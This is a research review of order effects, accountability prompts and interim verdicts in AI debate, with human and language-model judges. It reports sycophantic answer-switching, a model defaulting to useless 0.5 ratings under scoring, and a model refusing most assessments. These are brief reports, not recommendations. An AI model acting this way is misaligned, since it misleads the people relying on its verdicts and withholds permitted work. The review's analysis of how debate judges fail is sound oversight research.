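*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four studies, reports five experiments with 507 human judges. The topics were scientific developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules. Judges chose between two statements and rated their confidence, read three rounds of short simultaneous speeches, and then answered again. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

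| Study | Speeches | When judges gave a verdict | Who set the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Simultaneous openings, then alternating | Before the debate and after every round | The judge |
| Khan and colleagues | Simultaneous | Once, at the end | The researchers (three rounds) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debater A, then debater B, in each round | Before and after the debate | The researchers (three rounds) |
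| Carro and colleagues | Simultaneous | Before and after the debate | The researchers (three rounds) |

Carro and colleagues paid an average of £16.93 an hour in the basic debate experiment and between £10.40 and £19.63 in the others, with bonuses for some participants. Rahman and colleagues paid about $16 an hour for the survey from which they recruited their judges. These averages do not show whether judges had a reason to hurry. People paid a fixed fee earn more per hour if they skim, and Kruglanski and Freund found that time pressure increases primacy. Carro and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding people who finished too quickly or failed an attention check.

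### What is known about order

Khan and colleagues measured something close to an order effect in human judges. They randomly assigned the two answers to positions A and B, with A's speech first in every round, and checked whether accuracy depended on the position of the correct answer. They describe the bias among people as "minimal", but also as similar to that of GPT-4-Turbo, and they had model judges assess every debate in both positions to cancel the bias. The bias was larger among people who saw only the question and the two answers, perhaps because position matters more when judges have little else to go on. Because A was both the first label and the first speech, the measure cannot separate the effects of the two.

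Carro and colleagues likewise presented each debate in both orders, so a preference for the first or last speech would cancel out on average. This protects the overall accuracy figure but can hide a large order effect. If judges were right 93% of the time when the correct side came first and 83% when it came second, they would average 88%. The 10-point gap could matter more than the average to anyone relying on the verdict in a single debate.

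There is little evidence about how human judges respond to alternating speeches. Carro and colleagues avoided this format because an earlier study with language models as judges had found that it can favour the second speaker. Liu and colleagues' human judges sided with the first speaker about 60% of the time, but the study used only four stories, so the cause is unclear. It would therefore be a mistake to choose a remedy by assuming that people who judge AI debates show either primacy or recency.

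### Making judges accountable

If Tetlock's timing result carries over to AI debate, judges should be told before the first round that they are accountable. They should also be told before they are asked for an initial verdict, because giving one is part of the judging. This is a problem for designs like those of Rahman and Carro, in which judges commit to a verdict before reading anything. An accountable judge who expects a reviewer to see that verdict may spend the debate defending it, as people in Tetlock's 1989 experiment defended opinions they had already stated.

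Khan and colleagues estimated how often people could guess correctly without reading a debate. In a separate experiment, judges answered a different batch of questions without a transcript and were right 60% of the time. This method needs extra questions and judgments, but people who read a debate have no earlier answer to defend. If researchers need a first answer from the same person on the same question, they could promise that the reviewer will never see it.

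The reviewer should be someone whose opinion the judge cannot guess. The company that built the debaters may be a poor choice if it would prefer one answer, because judges might lean toward that answer to please it. The debaters are also a poor audience for the judge's probabilities. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, debaters could see the judge's latest probability and adapt their arguments to it. This may help them address the judge's doubts, but it also makes the judge's leaning public, which could make it harder to abandon.

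A leaderboard like the one Michael and colleagues used makes judges accountable for outcomes, but it works only because the researchers already know the answers. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check this way. One substitute is to reward judges for agreeing with one another, but this can reward a shared bias. Suppose that 60% of judges side with the first speaker in every debate, whoever is right, and that the correct side speaks first half the time. A judge who always chose the first speaker would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 60% of the time, while a judge who was always right would agree only 50% of the time.

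Without an answer key, it makes more sense to hold judges accountable for how they reached the verdict. A reviewer could ask what the strongest argument on each side was, whether the other side answered it, and what would have changed the judge's mind. The reviewer can check the replies against the transcript without knowing the correct answer. If the speeches in each round were simultaneous, the reviewer could also read each pair in the opposite order from the judge, which would make them less likely to share an order bias.

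Some existing studies contain parts of this remedy. Rahman and colleagues asked judges for a written explanation after the final verdict. The judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each, so most would have expected this request by their second debate. The researchers had picked them from a larger group for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. But the interface did not require them to defend their explanations to anyone, and the study had no comparison group of judges who were excused from explaining. Announcing the request in advance might add little for experienced judges like these, but it might matter more for people like Carro's participants, who each judged a single debate.

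In one of Carro's experiments, judges discussed their answers afterwards in a chat room with other participants, much like the discussion that Tetlock's accountable participants expected. The debate raised these judges' accuracy by 11 points, from 52% to 63%, compared with 16 points in the basic experiment. The discussion then left accuracy almost unchanged. These results give no sign that expecting a discussion makes people better judges, but the experiment did not test early accountability. That would require telling some judges about the discussion before they read the debate and others only afterwards.

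Accountability can also correct only the judge's own mistakes. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the judge had misread or missed something in 25% of them. Since judges were wrong in 12% of debates, inattention played a part in about 3% of all debates. The comparable figure is about 6% in the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran. Accountability might reduce other mistakes too, such as trusting a false intuition. But in two-thirds of the wrongly judged debates in Khan's study, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor evidence, and a more careful judge cannot supply quotations that the debaters left out.

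Accountability may also do harm. In these debates one side argues for a wrong answer, so the judge has to discount much of what it says. Pantazi and colleagues found that mock jurors who knew early that they were accountable became worse at telling true statements from false ones. Khan and colleagues partly protected judges by having software mark which quotations really came from the story. In a survey completed by 16 of the 21 judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. It therefore seems sensible to ask accountable judges to tie their reasons to evidence they can check, though nobody has shown that this would prevent the problem Pantazi and colleagues found.

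### Suspending judgment when the judge can stop

The instruction "Do not decide until the debate is over" is clear when someone else sets the length of the debate, but it makes much less sense when the judge can end the debate on becoming confident, because the judge then has to reach a view to know when to stop. Stopping early also has a more drastic effect than paying less attention to later speeches. If the judge stops after one round, the debaters never write the later speeches, so even an open-minded judge cannot take them into account.

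Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the wrongly judged debates between people (only about six debates), the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8% (about two debates), the judge had stopped immediately after switching sides, before either debater could respond to the new view. Judges may also have stopped early in many debates that they judged correctly, so these figures do not show how much early stopping reduced accuracy.

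The penalty for continuing does not fully explain the early stopping, because it was small compared with the value of a useful reply. Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 90% sure of an answer. Stopping there gives an expected score of

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.47.

Now suppose the next round has a one-in-six chance of bringing the judge's confidence back to 50%, and will otherwise raise it to 98%. Continuing then gives an expected score of about −0.33, even after the penalty of 0.05. This judge should ask for another round despite being confident, because a judge should stop only when another round is unlikely to change much.

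A judge's confidence is an unreliable signal for stopping a debate. In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who were at least 95% confident at the end were right 88% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that judges with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right only 75% of the time. Khan's judges tended to be underconfident, and those who were at least 75% confident after a debate without questions were right 94% of the time. A threshold that is safe for one set of questions could therefore allow too many errors on another. These figures also come from the end of the debate, and confidence after one round may be even less reliable because the judge has heard fewer objections.

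The simplest solution is to fix the number of rounds, as in the three later studies. But some debates will then run on after the matter is clear, while others will end too soon. In Khan's survey, 44% of judges said that more than three rounds would be useful.

Michael and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule that requires at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind. In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, a judge who switched to Alaska on hearing about the passport would have to wait for Bob's answer about expedited service. This rule lets judges save time on easy questions but keeps them from acting on an argument before anyone has had a chance to answer it. However, judges must report their leaning after every round, so the rule cannot be combined with a single response at the end.

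Judges could be told that they may lean toward an answer but should treat the question as open until the last round. To give them a more specific task than trying to feel undecided, they could ask how easily a debater could have made each argument if the answer it supports were wrong. A vague appeal to a character's personality would be easy to make for either answer, but a verified quotation that directly contradicts the opposing answer would be harder to find for the wrong side.

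In the survey, none of Khan's judges said that they usually decided after the first round. This is only weak evidence that the instruction to suspend judgment is unnecessary, because the group was small and Klein and O'Brien found that people make up their minds sooner than they expect. The instruction should come before the first round, since Luchins's midpoint warning caused a recency effect.

### Ratings after every round

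Round-by-round probabilities show when the judge's opinion moved. Michael and colleagues used them to calculate how much judges learned from each round. They found that judges gained an average of 0.09 bits of information about the correct answer from a round of debate between people, and almost none from a round between copies of GPT-4. The ratings also revealed the last-minute changes of mind, which a single final answer would have hidden. Someone who trains AI debaters could use such ratings to find the speeches that persuaded the judge, then check whether they contained good arguments or tricks.

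Asking judges after a debate what persuaded them is a poor substitute for collecting ratings during it, as the law students in the taxi-driver case showed. But such ratings may change the final verdict, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether interim verdicts entrench a view, strengthen recency effects or do nothing.

The belief-adjustment model shows how recency could build up in a debate. Suppose two debaters alternate for three rounds, and each of the six speeches has a value of 0.4 for the speaker's own answer. The judge starts with support of 0.50 for the first speaker's answer, treats each speech as evidence for or against that answer, and updates after every speech, with both sensitivity constants set to 1. The table shows the judge's support for the first speaker's answer.

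| Round | After the first speaker | After the second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.4 = 0.65 | 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.4 = 0.63 | 0.63 − 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.38 |

Although both sides argued equally well, support for the first speaker's answer ends near 0.38, which favors the last speaker. If the other debater had gone first, support for the same answer would have ended near 0.62. Most of this order effect arises in the first round. Extra rounds add little because support after each full round settles at 0.375, however long the debate continues.

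A judge who weighs each round as a whole avoids this, because the two speeches combine to +0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and support stays at 0.50 in every round. In the model, the result depends on whether the judge adjusts after each speech or after each balanced pair.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for judges of AI debates. If each speech were worth 0.2 instead of 0.4, support would end at 0.46, a much smaller bias. Real speeches are rarely equal in strength, and a good reply can refute the argument before it. Liu's experiment found a first-speaker advantage, the opposite of the bias in this example, although Hogarth and Einhorn would expect recency in a short, complex debate where judges answer only once, at the end.

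The last speaker in an alternating debate has another advantage, even if the judge makes no errors, because nobody can answer the final speech. Simultaneous speeches remove this advantage, since both final speeches go unanswered. They still have to appear on the page in some order, so half the judges should see each order.

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge received both speeches in a round before giving a probability. This is better than asking for a rating after every speech, because the judge can weigh the two speeches together. However, the judge may still react to each speech in turn before writing anything down. If Hogarth and Einhorn were right that people update silently in complex tasks, this could happen even if the judge gave no ratings at all.

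Researchers could divide the judges into two groups. One group would rate every round, to show which arguments had an effect, while the other would answer only once, at the end, and give the official verdict. Comparing the two groups' final answers would show whether the ratings were changing people's conclusions. Hiding the ratings from the debaters would make rating less like a public commitment. Judges could still ask the debaters about anything unclear, though Khan and colleagues found that such exchanges did not improve accuracy.

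### An experiment to test the remedies

A decisive experiment would vary speaker order, accountability and response mode together. Each judge would read one three-round debate, in which one side would speak first in every round for half the judges and second for the rest. A third of the judges would be promised anonymity, a third would learn before the first round that they must explain their reasoning to a reviewer, and a third would learn this after the last round but before their final answer. Half of each third would give a probability after every round, and the other half would answer only at the end. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 groups, or cells.

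The debates should use simultaneous speeches, so that an experimenter can swap the two speeches in a round without separating a reply from the argument it answers. Judges should be told that the debaters wrote at the same time. Liu's experiment relied on a handful of stories. Using the debates that Carro and colleagues have already generated on 100 questions, in both orders, would avoid this limitation.

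For each combination of accountability and response mode, the order effect D from the murder-trial calculation would become

D = (average support for an answer when its speeches come first) − (average support when they come second).

To learn whether a remedy works, the experimenter must compare D in two conditions, which involves four cells. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, close to the 24 points among the law students in the taxi-driver case, and each cell has n judges, the standard error of the difference between the two values of D is

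√(4 × 25² / n) = 50/√n.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). To detect a 10-point change in the order effect,

10 = 2.8 × 50/√n, so √n = 14 and n = 196.

One such comparison therefore needs about 196 judges in each of four cells, or 784 people. All 12 cells would need 2,352, more than four times the total in Carro's five human experiments. If each debate took 11 minutes, as Rahman's did, and judges earned £16.93 an hour, paying all 2,352 would cost about £7,300. Two-thirds of the judges would also need a real review, because an announcement that nobody follows up would soon stop having an effect. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about 78 hours.

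If response mode makes no difference to how well accountability works, the experimenter can combine the two response modes when comparing early and late announcements, and 98 judges per cell would be enough. Testing whether response mode does make a difference requires many more judges, because it compares two differences between order effects. Detecting a 10-point gap between those two differences would require about 392 judges per cell, or 4,704 in all.

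That larger test would also help show whether late accountability fails because of self-defence or slanted memory. If self-defence is the cause, a late announcement should do more harm among judges who rated every round than among those who had said nothing.

The experimenter should start with the anonymous judges who answer only once, because they show which order effect, if any, the debates produce without a remedy. The experimenter should also record how often each group chooses the correct answer, since a remedy could make verdicts depend less on order by making judges less certain, without making them more accurate.

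## AI models as judges of debates

A language model can also judge a debate, and testing one is much easier than recruiting 2,352 people. A model retains nothing from an earlier run unless someone supplies it, so an experimenter can give the same model a debate in both orders and see whether its verdict changes.

The explanations of human order effects do not apply directly to AI models, since a model receives the whole transcript at once and does not tire or forget the opening speech overnight. Order can still matter because most language models process each word using only the words before it. The first speech therefore affects how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The model can draw equally on both speeches only when it gives its verdict at the end.

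Accountability is even harder to apply to a model. A model has no job or reputation to protect, so its only audience comes from its training or its prompt (the text it receives). Telling a model that a panel will question it might change its answer, because its training included many examples of people preparing for scrutiny. But the effect may differ from the one Tetlock found in people.

### How often the verdict flips

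In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge debates between stronger ones, a design that later researchers adopted. In the model experiments alongside their human study, Carro and colleagues showed the judge every debate in both orders by swapping the two simultaneous speeches in each round.

Three small open models favoured the speech that came first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct answer in 83.3% of debates when the correct side came first and in 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B did so in 67.7% and 27.3%. Since both orders used the same speeches, reversing the order changed at least 40% of each model's verdicts. Gemma's verdicts were also almost unrelated to which side was right, because it chose the first speech 68% of the time when that speech was correct and 73% when it was wrong.

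The order of the two sides even determined whether reading a debate made a model more or less accurate. When Carro and colleagues gave Gemma a true background belief about the topic, its accuracy before the debate was 77.0%. After the debate, its accuracy rose to 94.8% if the correct side came first, but fell to 29.3% if the correct side came second. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, showed no significant order effect in similar tests.

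In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 legal cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland, and had language models write arguments for each side. They then gave the arguments to 20 AI judges, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Three judges significantly favoured the first party, five significantly favoured the second, and the other 12 showed no significant preference.

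A judge with no overall preference can still be very sensitive to order. Let F be the share of verdicts that flip and P the share of all verdicts, across both orders, that go to the party presented first. Then

share choosing the first party both times = (F + 2P − 1)/2,

share choosing the second party both times = (F − 2P + 1)/2.

The table applies these formulas to five of the judges.

| Judge | Verdict flipped | Chose the first party both times | Chose the second party both times |
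|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking | 22% | 2% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24% | 19% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 30% | 28% |

Almost all of Mistral's flips favoured the later party. GPT-5 nano's went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

Some of these flips would probably have happened without a change of order, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Suttle and Lillis supplied no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common answer 92% of the time. Two independent runs at that rate could disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of the time, which is more than its 11% flip rate. The corresponding limits are 21% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5 nano, well below their flip rates. A better control would repeat each trial in the same order with the arguments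 included. The researchers also chose cases that experts disagree on, so easier cases might produce fewer flips.

More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out reasoning before it answers. It reports that thinking raised the model's consistency from 83–91% to 91–94% across several kinds of bias, including position bias. But in the legal cases, thinking raised the flip rate of the larger Qwen3-32B from 20% to 26%, while more reasoning lowered GPT-5 nano's from 58% to 31%.

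AI judges do not consistently favor one speaking position. Carro and colleagues found an advantage for the first speech in simultaneous debates, but they had earlier found an advantage for the second speaker in sequential debates. The second speaker's advantage may come partly from the chance to reply. Developers therefore have to measure the order effect for each model and debate format they use.

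### Early answers that stay in the conversation

An interim verdict works differently for a model than for a person. If the model gives one during a conversation, the verdict becomes part of the text the model reads before answering again, unless the developer deletes it.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports evidence that models' early mistakes can persist. The study compared 15 models on six kinds of writing and other generation tasks, giving them the full instructions either at once or over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread over several turns, and models that took a wrong turn did not recover. They resemble a judge who answers after the first round and then fails to revise, but only partly, because they had to produce something from incomplete instructions, whereas a debate judge knows the task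 from the start and has to weigh conflicting arguments.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not to an inability to handle several turns. Their method for addressing the misunderstanding substantially reduced the drop. If they are right, we can infer little from the drop about a judge whose only task is to choose between two stated answers.

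Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on changes of mind that more closely resembles an interim verdict in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told each model what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that adviser was, and asked for a final choice. The first answer remained visible in half the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the other half.

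Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. Simple copying does not explain this, because when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one in a task with obvious answers, the model usually changed the wrong answer.

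With its first answer hidden, however, Gemma made another error and switched too readily when an adviser disagreed. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds in favour of the model's answer should fall from 4:1 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7:1, or 63% confidence, so it should keep the answer. Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 96%. Even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

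The two errors partly cancelled. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was about 30 points too low when that answer was hidden, but only 9 points too high when it was visible. Deleting an interim verdict could therefore make a judge defer too much to the last objection instead of holding too firmly to its verdict. However, the advice was a single line about geography, with no arguments to evaluate, so neither figure predicts what would happen in a debate.

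Suttle and Lillis ran a similar test with legal arguments. They had each model judge a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side, either with or without its earlier decision in the conversation. Seeing the earlier decision reduced how often GPT-5.1 at low reasoning switched sides, from 19% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget switched more often when it saw its decision, 55% of the time compared with 11%. The researchers attribute this increase to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. In the ongoing conversation, the user appears to be disputing the model's answer. A debate puts less of this pressure on the judge because it presents two opposing positions and no obvious user opinion.

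In both models and people, then, an interim verdict can entrench a view or make it easier to overturn. A developer who wants to know how the judge's opinion changes during a debate can avoid this problem by running the judge separately on the first round, the first two rounds, and the whole debate, without showing it the answers from other runs. For a three-round debate in both orders, this takes six runs, and only the two that cover the whole debate would count toward the verdict.

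### Prompts about accountability and open-mindedness

The closest test of an accountability prompt comes from Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. A model had to rate how far to trust someone who reported the colour of a chip drawn from one of two urns. The model was not told that the reports were true 80% of the time. In one condition, it was told in the rules that each trust rating would be scored for accuracy, but it was never told whether a report was true.

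Expecting to be scored made most of the models less useful. Without scoring, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, at low reasoning effort, rated the reporter's reliability at 0.81 on average. With scoring, it almost always answered 0.5, the rating for a worthless report, through all 12 rounds. When it could also see after each round whether the report had been true, its rating rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved with scoring, and Claude Opus 5 did not change.

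This is outcome accountability, the kind that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found less useful for people. A debate judge under similar pressure might give every debate a 50% rating, which would eliminate the order effect but make the judge useless. Revealing the correct answer after each round would help only on practice questions that the developer can already answer.

The models had to explain their ratings in every condition, so the experiment did not test the effect of requiring reasons. Arnold and colleagues found the same justification, that the model had no track record for the reporter, given for ratings from 0.5 to 1.0. If stated reasons are so weakly connected to ratings, asking a debate judge to justify its verdict may produce a fluent explanation without changing the verdict.

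Arnold and colleagues did not measure order effects or compare an early announcement of scoring with a late one. Timing could matter for a model, since an instruction before the transcript can influence how the model processes every speech, while one after it can influence only the processing that follows. A late instruction may be too late for a juror whose memory is already slanted, but it need not be for a model, because the original words are still available to it. The developer can also give the model the whole transcript again after the instruction.

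Some evidence on other biases suggests that correction after a first judgment works well. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares a prompt that names a bias in advance with one that asks the model to criticise its first judgment for that bias and then judge again. The second method was the most accurate in most combinations of model and bias. For example, it raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 76% to 92% in a test of bias toward longer answers. The two methods differ in more than timing, because the second also gives the model another attempt.

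*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that specially written instructions reduced judging biases by up to 19%, and that asking the model to reflect on its judgment reduced them by up to 16%. These figures are the best results across several biases, so they do not show how much an order effect would shrink.

It is unclear what an instruction to suspend judgment means for a model that reads everything before it answers. The instruction makes most sense for a model that writes out its reasoning, since it might name a winner in the first sentence and then defend that choice. A developer could require the model to assess both sides first. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) offers slight support for this approach. Models ranked the arguments in online debates, and their accuracy differed between early and late arguments. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning reduced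 the difference. However, the comparison did not swap the arguments' positions, so the early and late ones may have differed in difficulty.

Neither Carro and colleagues nor Suttle and Lillis compared judges with and without an instruction to suspend judgment or prepare a justification. A direct test would put each instruction before the transcript in some runs and after it in others, and count how often the verdict flips. As a control, other runs should have a neutral sentence of the same length in the same two places, because Suttle and Lillis found that even legally irrelevant changes to the input can alter a verdict.

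The instruction should also not simply tell the model to ignore the order. When Arnold and colleagues told luna to treat the reporter's description as irrelevant, it refused to assess 63% to 93% of the reporters in each group, including those with no description.

### Judging both orders

When the judge is a model, a developer can correct for the order of the arguments without changing how the model processes the debate. The simplest method is to run the model once in each order and average the two probabilities.

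Suppose a judge would give answer A 60% support if order had no influence, but adds 15 points to whichever side comes first. A gets 75% when its speeches come first and 45% when they come second. The verdict changes with the order, but the average is still 60%. Averaging the two orders removes the bias completely only if the advantage is the same size in both. If A would get 95% without the bias, the judge cannot add the full 15 points when A comes first, because support cannot exceed 100%, so the average would be too low.

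Averaging verdicts instead of probabilities would lose this information, because one vote for each side is a tie. More runs in the same order would reduce the random variation between runs but not the 15-point bias, which would be present in every run.

Now suppose the debaters spoke in turn, and the second speaker gained 20 points by rebutting the first speech. The judge still adds 15 points to the side that comes first on the page. The table shows A's support in each case.

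| Who actually spoke first | A first on the page | B first on the page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| B | 95% | 65% | 80% |

If A spoke first, averaging the judge's figures for the two page orders removes the 15-point bias but leaves A at 40%, so B wins. B still has the advantage of speaking second, because its rebuttal is in the transcript in either page order. To remove this advantage, the developer must hold a second debate in which B speaks first. A's average across all four figures is then 60%.

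Printing a sequential debate in reverse puts rebuttals before the arguments they answer. If this confuses the judge, the effect of page order is no longer constant, so averaging the judgments from both orders can't remove it.

An experiment in *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) suggests that speaking order can change a debate's outcome by a similar amount. One stronger model and two weaker ones took turns for four rounds and settled the answer by majority vote. When the stronger and weaker models started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group was also slightly more accurate when the stronger model spoke first (68.8% compared with 66.4%).

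The same paper cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that reordered viewpoints the models had already written independently. The later viewpoints had more influence. So reordering finished texts can have the opposite effect from changing who speaks first. In both experiments, however, the models were participants and not separate judges.

Xu and colleagues partly offset the disadvantage of speaking last by telling the stronger model to be less agreeable. This raised its influence from 58.8% to 68.4%, less than half the way to the figure for speaking first. A longer debate may also weaken the effect of speaking order. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. The first speaker pulled the agents' attitudes toward its side in the early rounds, but this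 effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

Even four runs per question cannot guarantee a fair result, because the two sides may not benefit equally from speaking second. If a rebuttal were worth 5 points to A and 20 to B, the two averages would be 40% and 65%, and the final figure 52.5%. Averaging cannot show whether B gained more because of a bias toward the more skilful debater or because B had the better case, since a true answer should be easier to defend against objections.

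### Discarding verdicts that flip

A stricter method accepts a verdict only if the judge reaches it with the speeches in both orders, and passes the other debates to a person or a better model. Results from Carro and colleagues show that this helps more with some judges than with others. Suppose that whenever Llama's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first speech. Llama would then have been right in both orders in 42.4% of debates and wrong in both in 16.7%, so its consistent verdicts would be right 42.4/59.1 = 72% of the time, compared with its average accuracy of 63% across the two orders. If some of the changes favoured the second speech instead, the 72% would be higher.

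The same calculation for Gemma gives 27.3/59.6 = 46%, and flips in the other direction would lower that figure. Gemma's verdicts were no better than chance even when they did not depend on order. Llama's 72% is not clearly an improvement either, because Llama answered 74% of all the questions correctly before reading any debate.

A model's confidence in its verdict cannot replace the second run. Gemma's average confidence stayed above 93% in every condition in which Carro and colleagues gave it a belief or a persona, even when its accuracy fell far below 50%. A developer who kept only Gemma's confident verdicts would have kept many that depended on order.

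Unlike averaging, discarding would also remove verdicts, about a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the legal cases and more than a third of Mistral's. The discarded debates are likely to be the close ones, where a small advantage can change the winner, and these are often on the questions a developer most wants debated. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, the debaters would also learn mostly from easy cases.
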